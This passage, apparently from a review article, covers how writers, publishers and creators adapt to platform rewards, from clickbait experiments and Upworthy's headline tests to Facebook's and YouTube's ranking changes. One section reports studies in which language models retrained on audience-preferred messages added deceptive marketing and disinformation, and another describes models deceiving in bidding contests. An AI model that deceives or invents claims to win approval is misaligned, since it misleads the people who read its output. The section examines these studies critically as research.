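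Serra-Garcia then showed the summaries to several thousand people online and asked them questions about the research. Readers who saw only a summary by a writer paid for accuracy, and could look back at it, answered 57% of the questions correctly. Readers who saw only a summary by a writer paid for clicks scored 5.5 percentage points lower and knew much less about whom the researchers had studied. But 25% of readers clicked to learn more when the writer was paid for clicks, compared with 20% when the writer was paid for accuracy, and those who went on to the full materials answered about 82% correctly.

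The two effects pull against each other, and a rough calculation from these averages shows how they combine:

accuracy-paid: 0.80 × 57 + 0.20 × 82 = 62% correct

click-paid: 0.75 × 51.5 + 0.25 × 82 = 59% correct

Out of 100 readers, five click who would not otherwise have done so, and they gain about 25 points each. Twenty would have clicked anyway and neither gain nor lose much. The other 75 never click and lose 5.5 points each. At these rates, about 34% of readers would have to click for the gains in knowledge to offset the losses. Summaries whose writers were paid for shares did worse, with an overall loss of 6.2 points.

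When readers had to answer from memory, the loss among those who saw only an attention-seeking summary fell to between two and three points, because readers of the accurate summaries forgot the details too.

People who didn't click may also have come away with wrong beliefs. Serra-Garcia asked 501 readers whether doctors officially recommend five behaviours from the articles, such as sleeping in a rocking bed. Only one, vaccinating children against measles, was an official recommendation. Readers were somewhat more likely to think that doctors recommended the behaviours when the summary's writer was paid for clicks rather than accuracy, though the difference was again at the edge of significance. Even when the writer was paid for accuracy, between 50% and 72% of readers were wrong about each of the four behaviours that weren't official recommendations.

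### Language models trained on approval

Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write summaries. When told to attract attention, it cut accurate statements, as the freelancers had, but did not replace them with unsourced ones. The instruction put only weak pressure on the model, though, because it got no feedback on which summaries drew clicks.

*Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes an automated editor that competed against pairs of students in ranking contests, and *CSP* (2025) presents a simulator for running whole contests among agents. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou went further by retraining language models on the winning content.

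El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They instructed the models to stay true to the source in every task. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who each chose the one they would buy from, vote for or like. The simulations were based on short character sketches, some of them taken from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then retrained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

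The trained models beat the untrained ones, and GPT-4o, checking the messages for problems, flagged more of them. El and Zou's headline figures are:

- 6.3% more sales, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing
- 4.9% more votes, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric
- 7.5% more engagement on social media, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour

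The gains and harms are measured on different scales. "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch was chosen over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, compared with 50% for an even match. The harms are relative increases, often from a very low base. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, for example, was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

The sales and election pairs also mix results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained only on winning messages, but the 14.0% rise in deception comes from Llama trained on comments as well. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, but the election harms come from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. The table below shows each gain with the harms from the same run, for the models trained on comments.

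| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Messages flagged for populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
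| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% |

Most of the harms increased after training, but several of the increases are small. El and Zou ran each check three times on 1,024 messages. For Llama's sales pitches, the untrained model received 18, 26 and 26 flags and the trained one 28, 26 and 26, so the 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes almost entirely from one run. Qwen's social media result is much clearer, with about 17 flags before training and 49 after. Llama's disinformation on social media fell.

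El and Zou repeated the work with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates still rose. Populism increased by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%, and the number of flags on Llama's sales pitches now rose clearly, from 22–29 to 33–41. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou accept that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm.

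A test with 38 real people supports the gains. They compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent although the same people made many of them, so it overstates the certainty somewhat. The comparison also did not measure the harms, because nobody asked whether buyers had believed a false claim. El and Zou suggest that real people, who know things from outside the text, might punish invented details more than a simulated audience does.

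A larger problem is that El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Retraining a small model on its own output could make it less accurate whatever the audience prefers, so without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the change came from competition.

The paper has drawn little outside criticism. In a comment on *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a Language Log post mostly about the name, one reader mocked the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6%. El and Zou's own runs vary enough to support the complaint for the smaller effects.

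El and Zou's results on falsehood seem to contradict Serra-Garcia's, largely because the two studies count different things. El and Zou's disinformation check flags any number that is missing from the source, whether or not it is true. In one of their examples, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description does not mention. Serra-Garcia's coders would have classed that as a statement with no basis in the materials, the category that grew when freelancers worked for clicks. In both experiments, writers rewarded for attention added things their sources did not support.

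More deception doesn't always win more contests. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes language models that bid against one another and deceived in most contests, even without being told they could. Explicit permission raised GPT-5's deception density score from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't improve its win rate. In longer exchanges, one group of models won 80% of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. Deception may help a bidder up to a point and then reduce its chances of winning.

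### From contests to platforms

Unlike most observations of real platforms, these experiments have a reward set by the researcher and a comparison group working under a different one. They show that producers adapt quickly. A $5 bonus was enough to change what professionals wrote, and within five rounds students shortened their texts or dropped the words they were competing on.

The sizes of these effects may differ outside the experiments. Serra-Garcia's readers lost knowledge overall because only a quarter of them clicked. With a higher click rate or a more informative page behind the link, the same headlines could have left readers better informed on average. The students were competing for exam points in a subject they were studying, and could rewrite their whole text every round without penalty. Real publishers have more money at stake, which should increase the pressure, but their reputations,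 older pages and legal duties make change harder. Serra-Garcia's freelancers had no byline to protect, but knowing they were in a research study may have made them more careful than usual.

No contest has yet included everything that drives a real platform. The students got repeated feedback but had no readers, while the freelancers had readers but wrote only once and got no feedback. El and Zou's models learned from their audience, but in a single round of training. The writers in all of these experiments also stayed to the end, whereas a website that loses its traffic may close and be replaced by one whose owner already writes in the winning style. Over several years, that turnover could matter more than what individual writers learn.

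Two comparisons with real content suggest that the behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory. Serra-Garcia compared the freelancers' headlines with news stories, blogs and tweets about the same articles. Claims that contradicted the research were rare in all of them, at no more than 4% of online headlines, but material with no basis in the research was common. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) traces past versions of real web pages and finds changes like those in the student contests, including pages growing more similar to the previous top result. However, the owners of those pages may not have been trying to rank for the study's queries, and pages on the same subject can also grow alike because their authors read the same news.

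## Curiosity headlines, headline tests and Facebook's 2014 clickbait rules

Upworthy, a US website that Eli Pariser and Peter Koechley started in 2012, combined real readers, repeated feedback and a live platform, which the laboratory contests never did. The founders wanted to draw large audiences to social causes. At first their staff made little material of their own. They found other people's videos, wrote new headlines for them and spread them through Facebook. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) describe an early success, a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" that drew 17 million views after the founders changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

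The new caption is a curiosity-gap headline, which withholds the key fact so that readers must click to learn it. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Upworthy averaged 75,000 Facebook likes per post, about 12 times as many as any other news organization. Poynter reported in 2013 that more than half of Upworthy's referrals came from Facebook. The site had 87 million visitors in November 2013. Other publishers copied its headline style.

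### How Upworthy picked a headline

Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). They paired the most promising few with images and tested these "packages" on visitors to Upworthy's own site. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the procedure from company databases and interviews with seven current and former employees. Software picked one of about five packages at random for each visitor and showed it beside or below another article. Editors watched the clicks on a dashboard and ended the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then published one package, not always the one with the most clicks, or wrote new ones and tested again.

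One of these tests used a video in which a girl answers questions about cartoons of children. In the best of the four headlines, the writer claimed to have known which cartoon she would pick and to have felt crushed anyway, and 1.10% of the people who saw it clicked. The worst, which announced something troubling about the world, got clicks from 0.66%. None of the four revealed the girl's answer, so the test could not show how a plain summary would have done.

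A single test could also mislead. By the archive's totals, the average package got about 3,570 showings and 54 clicks. Chance alone moves a count of 54 by about 7 clicks either way, or 14%. A gap as wide as the one between the cartoon headlines would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance, and many smaller gaps would not be. The dashboard's "significance" figure compared a package's clicks with those of earlier packages on the same pages, so it did not measure statistical significance. Editors who stop a test when they like the results will also tend to stop it when chance has put one package ahead.

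Upworthy's tests measured clicks by people already on its site, but a post on Facebook also needed likes, comments and shares, so the winning headline was a guess at what would do well there. The method falls between reverse engineering, in which producers work out what a ranking algorithm rewards, and blind selection, because the editors knew they wanted clicks but didn't need to know why a headline won.

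### What the tests found

Upworthy merged with Good Worldwide in 2017, and Good gave the test records to the researchers. The archive contains 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks. Research teams first received 4,873 tests, formed hypotheses from them, and registered these before seeing the rest, which makes it hard to present a chance pattern as a finding.

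Robertson and colleagues compared 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word brought in about three more clicks per 10,000 showings. Sad words raised the click rate, joyful and fearful words lowered it, and angry words had no measurable effect. Upworthy objected in a reply that a headline such as "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong" contains two negative words but is not negative. That is a fair objection to the word "negativity", but it doesn't affect the finding that such words drew clicks.

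Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, studied 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same story. Headlines tended to get more clicks if they were longer or used negative words or pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they", and fewer if they used "we". Positive words had no reliable effect. A model using all these features picked the headline with more clicks in 54.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among the pairs with the largest difference in clicks, it was right only 58.3% of the time.

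Simple wording also helps, but only slightly. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) report in *Reading dies in complexity* that simpler headlines drew more clicks in 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post* and in the Upworthy data. At Upworthy, the correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in clicks was 0.022, which accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. Gligorić and colleagues, who measured only readability, found no effect. Shulman and colleagues also asked professional writers, many of them journalists, to pick the winners of six *Washington Post* tests, and they averaged 3.09 correct answers, about what chance would give. If neither professionals nor style rules can predict winners, a publisher who wants clicks has good reason to test many headlines.

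Earlier findings were mixed on whether vague headlines attract readers. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected nine published results. Curiosity headlines did worse than summaries in three, better in two, and not clearly different in four. Their explanation, drawn from the psychology of curiosity, is that people are most curious when they know something about a subject but not everything, so a headline can reveal too little as well as too much.

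To test this, they scored each headline for concreteness by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62, and the names of people and places count as 5. They then compared headlines within 8,977 tests that kept the image constant:

| Average concreteness of the headlines in a test | Share of tests | Headline that drew more clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | The more concrete one |
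| 2.58 to 3.06 | 40.4% | No reliable difference |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | The vaguer one |

In the vaguest tests, their model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a fairly concrete headline and 0.86% for a fairly vague one. In the most concrete tests, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* reports the same general pattern in later experiments, where people were more likely to read a chapter after learning that they already knew about a third of the material.

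So readers limit how well teasing works, even without a platform rule. The limit was loose, though, since even at Upworthy about half of the tests had room for a vaguer headline. Upworthy's readers may also have liked teasing more than most people do, as Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge. Concreteness is also only a rough measure of how much a headline leaves out. "The Dog Barked At The Deliveryman And His Reaction Was Priceless", which Facebook later published as an example of clickbait, is full of concrete words but doesn't say what the reaction was.

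### The fault in 22% of the tests

In a fair test with random assignment, each package is shown roughly the same number of times. Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson noticed that in some Upworthy tests the numbers were too uneven to be due to chance. Matias, who co-led the archive project, reports that an investigation found the uneven tests fell between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, and that the imbalance varied with the hour at which Upworthy published the article.

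The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic. Upworthy's software chose packages at random, but the cache seems to have saved a page with one package and shown it to everyone until the copy expired, then done the same with the next. If one headline ran at noon and another at midnight, a difference in clicks might come from different readers rather than the headlines. In a formal correction in December 2024, Matias, Munger and colleagues counted 7,004 suspect tests, or 22%, and advised researchers to leave them out of any study of cause and effect.

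Matias's team alerted seven groups that had published causal findings from the archive. The groups repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and no finding changed materially. Robertson and colleagues' results on negative words were nearly identical, as were Gligorić and colleagues' results on pronouns and length. This is reassuring but not surprising, because more than 25,000 sound tests remained. The Upworthy half of the simplicity study most deserves a second look, because it found a very small effect and used nearly every test in the main release, including suspect ones.

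The faulty months include Upworthy's peak and the start of its decline. For that period, the archive reliably shows which headlines Upworthy wrote, but not which ones worked.

### Facebook's rules, 2013 to 2017

Facebook announced its first relevant change in December 2013. Facebook engineers Kacholia and Ji (2013) wrote in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* that people in surveys preferred links to good articles over the latest meme, so News Feed, Facebook's ranked feed, would favour "high quality" articles over meme photos hosted on other sites. They did not mention clickbait. They also said Facebook would pay closer attention to how often people clicked on articles on their phones, which on its own should have helped publishers with clickable headlines.

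Lars Backstrom, who managed News Feed, told a reporter that Facebook judged quality mostly by source, so it might rate one publisher's work high and another's low. He denied targeting particular sites such as BuzzFeed or Upworthy, according to Nieman Lab's *This Week in Review* (2013). US government staff who spoke to Facebook for *Facebook News Feed Algorithm Update* (2013), a guide for federal agencies, got the impression that the company wanted to separate news links from meme images. If Facebook did mark down whole sources, a publisher it rated low could not have recovered quickly by rewriting its headlines.

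Facebook's first rule against clickbait came in August 2014. In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang, both Facebook employees, describe a feedback loop in which teasing links drew many clicks, so the ranker showed them to more people and placed them higher. Yet in a survey, people said that 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. Facebook responded by adding two signals: whether people who clicked a link spent time away from Facebook or came straight back, and the ratio of clicks to likes, comments and shares.

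Suppose two links each draw 100 clicks. Most readers of the first spend several minutes on the article, and ten like or share it afterwards. Seventy readers of the second return to Facebook within seconds, and one likes it. A ranker that counts only clicks ranks them equally. The August signals put the first one ahead, and the software doesn't need to examine either headline. A publisher could still do well with a teasing headline if it led to a long video that moved people to share it, which is roughly what Upworthy was trying to offer.

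In August 2016, Facebook tried again to reduce clickbait. Its vice president for News Feed, Adam Mosseri, said the company received thousands of complaints about clickbait a day, according to Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016). In *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) say the earlier rule had helped but publishers still relied on such headlines. Facebook staff had sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated its contents. Software then learned which phrases were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as email spam filters do. Facebook lowered the ranking of all links from pages and websites that consistently posted clickbait, and lifted the penalty if they stopped.

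*New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, May 2017) announced that Facebook would judge individual posts as well as whole sources, and would detect headlines that withhold information separately from those that exaggerate. Facebook also began testing the system in other languages and had added ten by the end of 2018. In June 2017, it limited the reach of people who frequently posted large numbers of links, according to Reuters' *Facebook Is Changing Its News Feed Algorithm Again* (2017).

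Publishers can evade a filter based on phrases more easily than one based on reading time. A writer can drop "you won't believe" and withhold the same fact in different words, so the platform has to keep updating its software with new phrases. But reading time is of little use for judging a new post that few people have clicked on yet.

### Why Upworthy's audience fell

The dates fit poorly with the usual story that Upworthy grew on curiosity headlines until Facebook cracked down on them. Digiday, a trade publication, introduced Pariser with that story in *Upworthy's Eli Pariser on Facebook*. The table lists the visitor numbers Upworthy gave NPR for *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* beside Facebook's changes.

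| Month | Upworthy's monthly visitors | Facebook's change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 87 million | – |
| December 2013 | 68 million | Favours "high quality" articles over meme photos |
| January 2014 | 49 million | – |
| August 2014 | – | Counts time away and the ratio of clicks to likes, comments and shares |
| November 2014 | About 20 million | – |
| August 2016 | – | Looks for clickbait phrases |

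Upworthy's monthly audience fell by 67 million in the year after its peak. It had already lost 38 million of that by January, seven months before Facebook's first clickbait rule. When Facebook began filtering clickbait phrases, Upworthy's audience had been below a quarter of its peak for nearly two years.

The December 2013 change is a more likely cause, because the timing fits and other viral publishers also lost traffic. According to the audience-measurement firm comScore, cited in Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*, traffic between November and January fell by 51% at Upworthy, 47% at Elite Daily, 22% at Vice and 16% at Huffington Post. Andrew Lipsman of comScore thought seasonal swings could not explain drops of 30%. But monthly Facebook referrals to Mental Floss, a trivia magazine, rose from 1.9 million in November to 3.7 million in December, as Poynter (2014) reported.

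Facebook engineers later told *The New York Times Magazine* that people clicked on headlines like Upworthy's but didn't stay long on the sites, and that many such stories got few shares for their clicks. A Facebook spokesperson told NPR that the company stood by that account of why Upworthy's clicks had fallen. This explanation is the best evidence that ranking mattered, but it describes the signals of August 2014 and doesn't explain what happened the winter before. It also seems at odds with Upworthy's record number of likes, although a post can have many likes but few per click.

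Other comparisons suggest a cause other than Facebook. BuzzFeed grew from 22.6 million to 26 million users between November and January. Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* suggested that BuzzFeed may have grown because it employed hard-news reporters or because it bought advertising on Facebook. Distractify, an Upworthy imitator, shrank in December according to Business Insider but grew according to an analysis on HuffPost.

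The share of Upworthy's traffic coming from Facebook stayed about the same between December and January, according to comScore figures in Digiday. Suppose that 60 of every 100 visits came from Facebook in December and that total visits then fell to 72, in line with Upworthy's own numbers. If only the visits from Facebook had fallen, Facebook would have supplied 32 of the remaining 72, or 44%. Because its share held steady instead, visits from other sources must have fallen in roughly the same proportion. That could happen if Upworthy had fewer popular stories that month, or if visits from elsewhere depended on people first finding the stories on Facebook.

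Upworthy's leaders explained its falling traffic in several ways over the years. In early 2014, Koechley said that November had been a "huge crazy spike" and that he had expected a fall. The HuffPost analysis supports this, tracing much of the November peak to two exceptionally popular posts. Koechley added that Upworthy had used its success to become choosier, running fewer uplifting stories that had nothing to do with problems such as inequality or racism. That spring, as traffic kept falling, Pariser called the decline both Upworthy's own fault and a choice, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy's Traffic Is Still Headed Down* (2014). Amy O'Leary, whom Upworthy hired to run its editorial side, would not blame one Facebook change when Fortune (2015) asked her. By the time of the NPR interview, Pariser said a big part of the reason was that Facebook wanted to promote its own content.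 None of these accounts is disinterested, since a company that depends on Facebook and sells advertising has reasons to describe a fall as a choice.

Upworthy has since said that its headline style lost its novelty around 2014, and the archive partly supports this. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates fell steadily over the site's life. Their estimate implies that a story published one standard deviation later, or about eight months if the tests ran at a steady pace, had 27% lower odds of a click. This effect was far larger than that of any word they studied. The clicks came from people already on Upworthy's own pages, where Facebook's ranker did not choose the headlines. Facebook could still have changed which people arrived, and Upworthy redesigned its pages during those years, so readers tiring of the style is a likely explanation but not the only one.

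Some of the early decline was almost certainly the end of a spike, since January's audience was still larger than October's. The December change probably deepened it, given how many similar sites shrank at once. Neither easily explains the drop from 49 million to 20 million over the rest of 2014, when the August rule, reader fatigue and Upworthy's own choices were also factors. The August rule can explain only part of that drop, because Upworthy was already shrinking in the spring. Separating the causes would require monthly figures for how often Facebook showed Upworthy's posts and how often people clicked on them, since a ranking change would reduce the showings and reader fatigue would reduce the clicks per showing.

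### What publishers did next

Upworthy laid off six people and moved from repackaging videos to original stories, as The Awl's *Platform Patched* reported. O'Leary told Fortune that "you can go crazy trying to game an algorithm". She also toned down the headlines. When a writer promised that a story would make readers cry, she asked whether the writer had cried while working on it. But the site still used teasing headlines. Eight months after the move, Digiday's *Upworthy's original content push is starting to show results* found that the headline of one of the site's most-viewed stories announced a comparison of Fiji Water with tap water without giving the result.

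Upworthy's next move, a shift to video, followed Facebook's ranking more closely. By 2016, Facebook was favouring video in News Feed, and Nieman Lab gave this and higher advertising rates as the reasons for the shift. Visitors to Upworthy's site had more than halved in a year, to 8.5 million in February 2016 by comScore's count, which runs well below Upworthy's own. Upworthy also made original videos in partnership with Facebook, and it told NPR that its content still reached about 200 million people a month through News Feed. It no longer tests rival headlines.

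Publishers that the ranking favoured also adapted. Jason English, the digital editor of Mental Floss, told Poynter that he had become more careful about which stories to put on Facebook. He also saw that older posts now stayed in the feed longer, so a new post could push down one that was still doing well. He concluded that it was sometimes better to post less often. After Facebook changed its feed again in 2018, many large publishers turned to other rankings, such as Google's, according to Gizmodo.

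Whether clickbait declined depends on the definition. Upworthy uses the word only for headlines that promise something the story doesn't deliver, and says it never published any, although Pariser told NPR that at least some of its work was clickbait. Facebook also counts headlines that withhold the main fact. Within that broader category, the most recognizable formula, "you won't believe what happens next", became a joke and fell out of favour, while milder versions of the same techniques spread.

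Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) traced that spread in *The evolution of online news headlines*, using about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. Headlines became longer, more negative and more like clickbait at outlets of both high and low journalistic quality, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Length and negative words also won clicks in Upworthy's tests, so the change is consistent with publishers keeping the kinds of headlines that did well. But the study has no comparison group of publishers free from the pressure for clicks, so it can't isolate that pressure as the cause. The Max Planck summary also lists cheaper production and a general change in style as possible causes, and headlines may have grown longer because on the web they don't have to fit a column of print.

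## How producers responded when platforms changed what they reward

Platforms sometimes create the kind of comparison group that Nickl and colleagues' study of headlines lacked, either by changing a rule that matters more to some producers than to others or by showing posts from randomly chosen producers to more people.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube's search and suggestions favoured videos that drew views. According to Business Insider, a team under Cristos Goodrow used machine learning to maximize clicks, and views surged, but people hopped from video to video instead of finishing them. In March 2012, YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how much viewing time they would add. In October it extended this to search, where hits and likes had been the main factors, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched*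 (2012).

Creators responded within months, and in opposite ways. YouTube reported in August that some had shortened their videos to raise retention, the share of a video that the average viewer watches, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. A hypothetical example shows why both seemed sensible. If viewers watch 75% of a 4-minute video and 40% of a 12-minute one, the short video has better retention but the long one gets more watch time (4.8 minutes against 3). YouTube said it was optimizing for how much a video added to the viewer's whole session, not for either figure alone. If viewers of the short video then watch ten more minutes of other videos and viewers of the long one leave, the short one adds 13 minutes and the long one 4.8.

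YouTube also said that total watch time rose immediately. Creators could hardly have remade their videos that fast, so most of the early gain probably came from reordering existing ones. The effect on production is much harder to determine, because the change applied to every creator at once and left no comparison group. Some daily vloggers had also worked out the value of 10- to 15-minute videos two or three years before the change, according to a creator writing on the blog Will Video for Food.

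### The ten-minute threshold

YouTube's advertising rules gave creators a separate reason to make longer videos. Videos shorter than ten minutes could carry only one ad break, while longer ones could carry any number. Although this rule affects payment rather than ranking, it allows a better test of whether creators reshape their work for a reward, because most didn't know about it until November 2015, when YouTube launched an editing tool that always showed the option to add multiple ad breaks.

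*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) studied 1.35 million videos, from January 2013 to January 2017, on 15,877 German channels that had typically made videos shorter than ten minutes before the tool appeared. Until then, the distribution of video lengths showed nothing unusual around ten minutes. Afterwards, videos bunched just past the mark, mostly on channels whose videos had already come close to it. The share of videos between ten and fourteen minutes rose on channels that ran ads but not on channels without them, a pattern that a general taste for longer videos would not produce.

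Kerkhof also examined whether the chance to show more ads changed what the videos were about. Creators who cared most about money might both lengthen their videos and chase popular subjects, so comparing channels that lengthened their videos with channels that didn't would be misleading. She instead used each channel's typical video length before November 2015, which creators had not chosen with the ten-minute threshold in mind. A creator whose videos ran nine minutes could reach ten more easily than one whose videos ran four.

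Each extra minute of earlier length made a channel 2.9 percentage points more likely to move into longer videos. It also made the channel's later videos 0.6 points less likely to cover a mainstream subject, meaning one tagged with a keyword among the 1% most viewed in its category that month. If earlier length affected subjects only through the chance to show more ads, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of that chance:

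0.6 / 2.9 ≈ 0.2, or about 20 percentage points fewer mainstream videos

That is a large fall from 45%. Kerkhof argues that ads put viewers off, so a creator who covers the same subjects as many others loses viewers by showing more ads. Creators therefore move to subjects with fewer rivals. Creators also uploaded about two more videos a month, an increase of 47%. Videos with more ad breaks drew more views but proportionally fewer likes.

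The simple comparison of the two groups of channels shows almost no difference in subjects, so the 20-point result depends entirely on the adjustment for earlier video length. Kerkhof's main check supports that adjustment, since before November 2015 a channel's typical video length did not predict changes in its subjects. But in a random sample of 500 channels with ads, the share of videos over ten minutes with more than one ad break rose only from 17.7% to 20.7%. It is a little surprising that an option so few creators used would have changed their subjects so much.

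The response was also uneven. Channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers, about half the sample, didn't change their subjects. Music, comedy and video-game channels hardly lengthened their videos, presumably because a song or a joke has a natural length. PremiumBeat reported that YouTube later lowered the threshold to eight minutes. If the rule caused the cluster, the cluster should have moved there too.

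### Thumbnails and titles

Creators can also change a video's thumbnail or title without changing the video itself. YouTube now offers a tool that shows rival versions to different viewers and picks the winner by watch time. Upworthy's dashboard counted clicks, which can favor a different version. Suppose YouTube shows each of two thumbnails to 1,000 people. The first gets 100 clicks and viewers stay for two minutes on average, while the second gets 60 clicks and viewers stay for five. The second wins because it produces 300 minutes of watch time against 200 for the first. A misleading thumbnail can still win on watch time if the people it misleads keep watching.

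An experiment described in *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) gave about a million users of a video platform access to titles written by AI. Watches rose by 1.6% and watch time by 0.9%. Creators with access to the titles made about as many videos as those in the comparison group, an average of 5.246 each against 5.240, with the same gap between uploads, so they don't appear to have switched to making fewer and better videos. The researchers think the titles helped the ranker find the right viewers. If so, creators can gain from a ranking system by describing their work better, without changing the work.

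### Giving creators more exposure at random

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, reports a randomized experiment on a large Asian short-video platform. For two weeks in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of videos by about 480,000 randomly chosen creators with fewer than 1,000 followers and left the ranking unchanged for a similar number. The creators whose videos were ranked higher got 266% more exposure than the others. They also uploaded 5.87% more videos, posted on 2.9% more days and replied to comments on their videos more often.

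The length of their videos did not change, and viewers liked and commented on them at about the same rate. On average, however, viewers did not want more videos from small creators. In a separate experiment, hiding half of small creators' videos from some viewers raised those viewers' watch time by 0.33%. A platform that looked only at that test would cut the exposure that encourages small creators to post.

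Twitter ran a similar experiment on 4.9 million users in September 2021, multiplying the ranking scores of a third of them by 16 for two weeks (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026, *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*). Over the following two weeks, the boosted users posted more than the others and spent about six more minutes (1%) on Twitter.

Users varied widely around that average. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one extra like, reply or retweet adds about 8 seconds of use for the average user, but more than two minutes for each of the most responsive 1%. These users tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter less regularly. The overall response was weak partly because the typical boosted user hardly received more attention than before. The boost nearly tripled the average number of likes, replies and retweets,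 from 269 to 724, but the median stayed at 8.

Producers respond more to larger jumps in attention. Srinivasan (2023) studied two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, and found that people posted more than twice as often for a month after one of their posts went viral. Posts did not go viral at random, but virality is unpredictable enough to make this reasonable evidence that the attention caused the extra posting.

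Ranking can also affect how much creators post by changing what they watch. In January 2021, a large video platform removed the videos of some of its most popular creators from the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of its users. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues followed 100,000 people who both watched and posted videos. Those whose feeds excluded these creators watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more. The platform had not changed how it ranked these users' own videos, and their follower numbers did not change, so they were not responding to a better reward. They may have had more time, or seeing less famous creators may have made success look more attainable, but the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

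Removing stars seems to have the opposite effect. Hu, Huang and Zhang cite a study by Foerderer and colleagues (2023) in which the remaining creators cut their output by 17–20% after a star left the platform. The results probably differ because a departing star can take viewers along, whereas the audience stayed in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

None of these experiments can show what would happen to total output if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. A boost moves some creators ahead of others, and as Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, multiplying everybody's score by 16 would leave the order unchanged. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* addresses this with a model in which creators decide only how much to post. If a creator holds a share p of a user's attention and each post costs c, the creator keeps posting until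 another post would cost more than it brings in:

number of posts = the sum of p × (1 − p) / c over all users

In a model with two creators and two users, each user prefers a different creator. If the ranker splits each user's attention evenly, each creator makes 0.5 / c posts, where c is the cost of making one post. If it gives each user's favourite 90% of that user's attention, each creator makes only 0.18 / c, because, as in exposure games, extra posts win little attention from users who already strongly favour one creator. In this example, more accurate matching pleases users today but lowers output by 64%. The paper, some of whose authors work at Meta, also reports that Instagram creators post more when the ranker sends them more traffic, but a confidentiality agreement prevents it from publishing the figures.

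### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook said that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which meant posts from friends and family and posts that started conversations. Facebook gave content from the media lower priority, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes, and gave comments and shares more weight in ranking the posts that remained. A publisher who complained about the new feed might have been objecting to either change.

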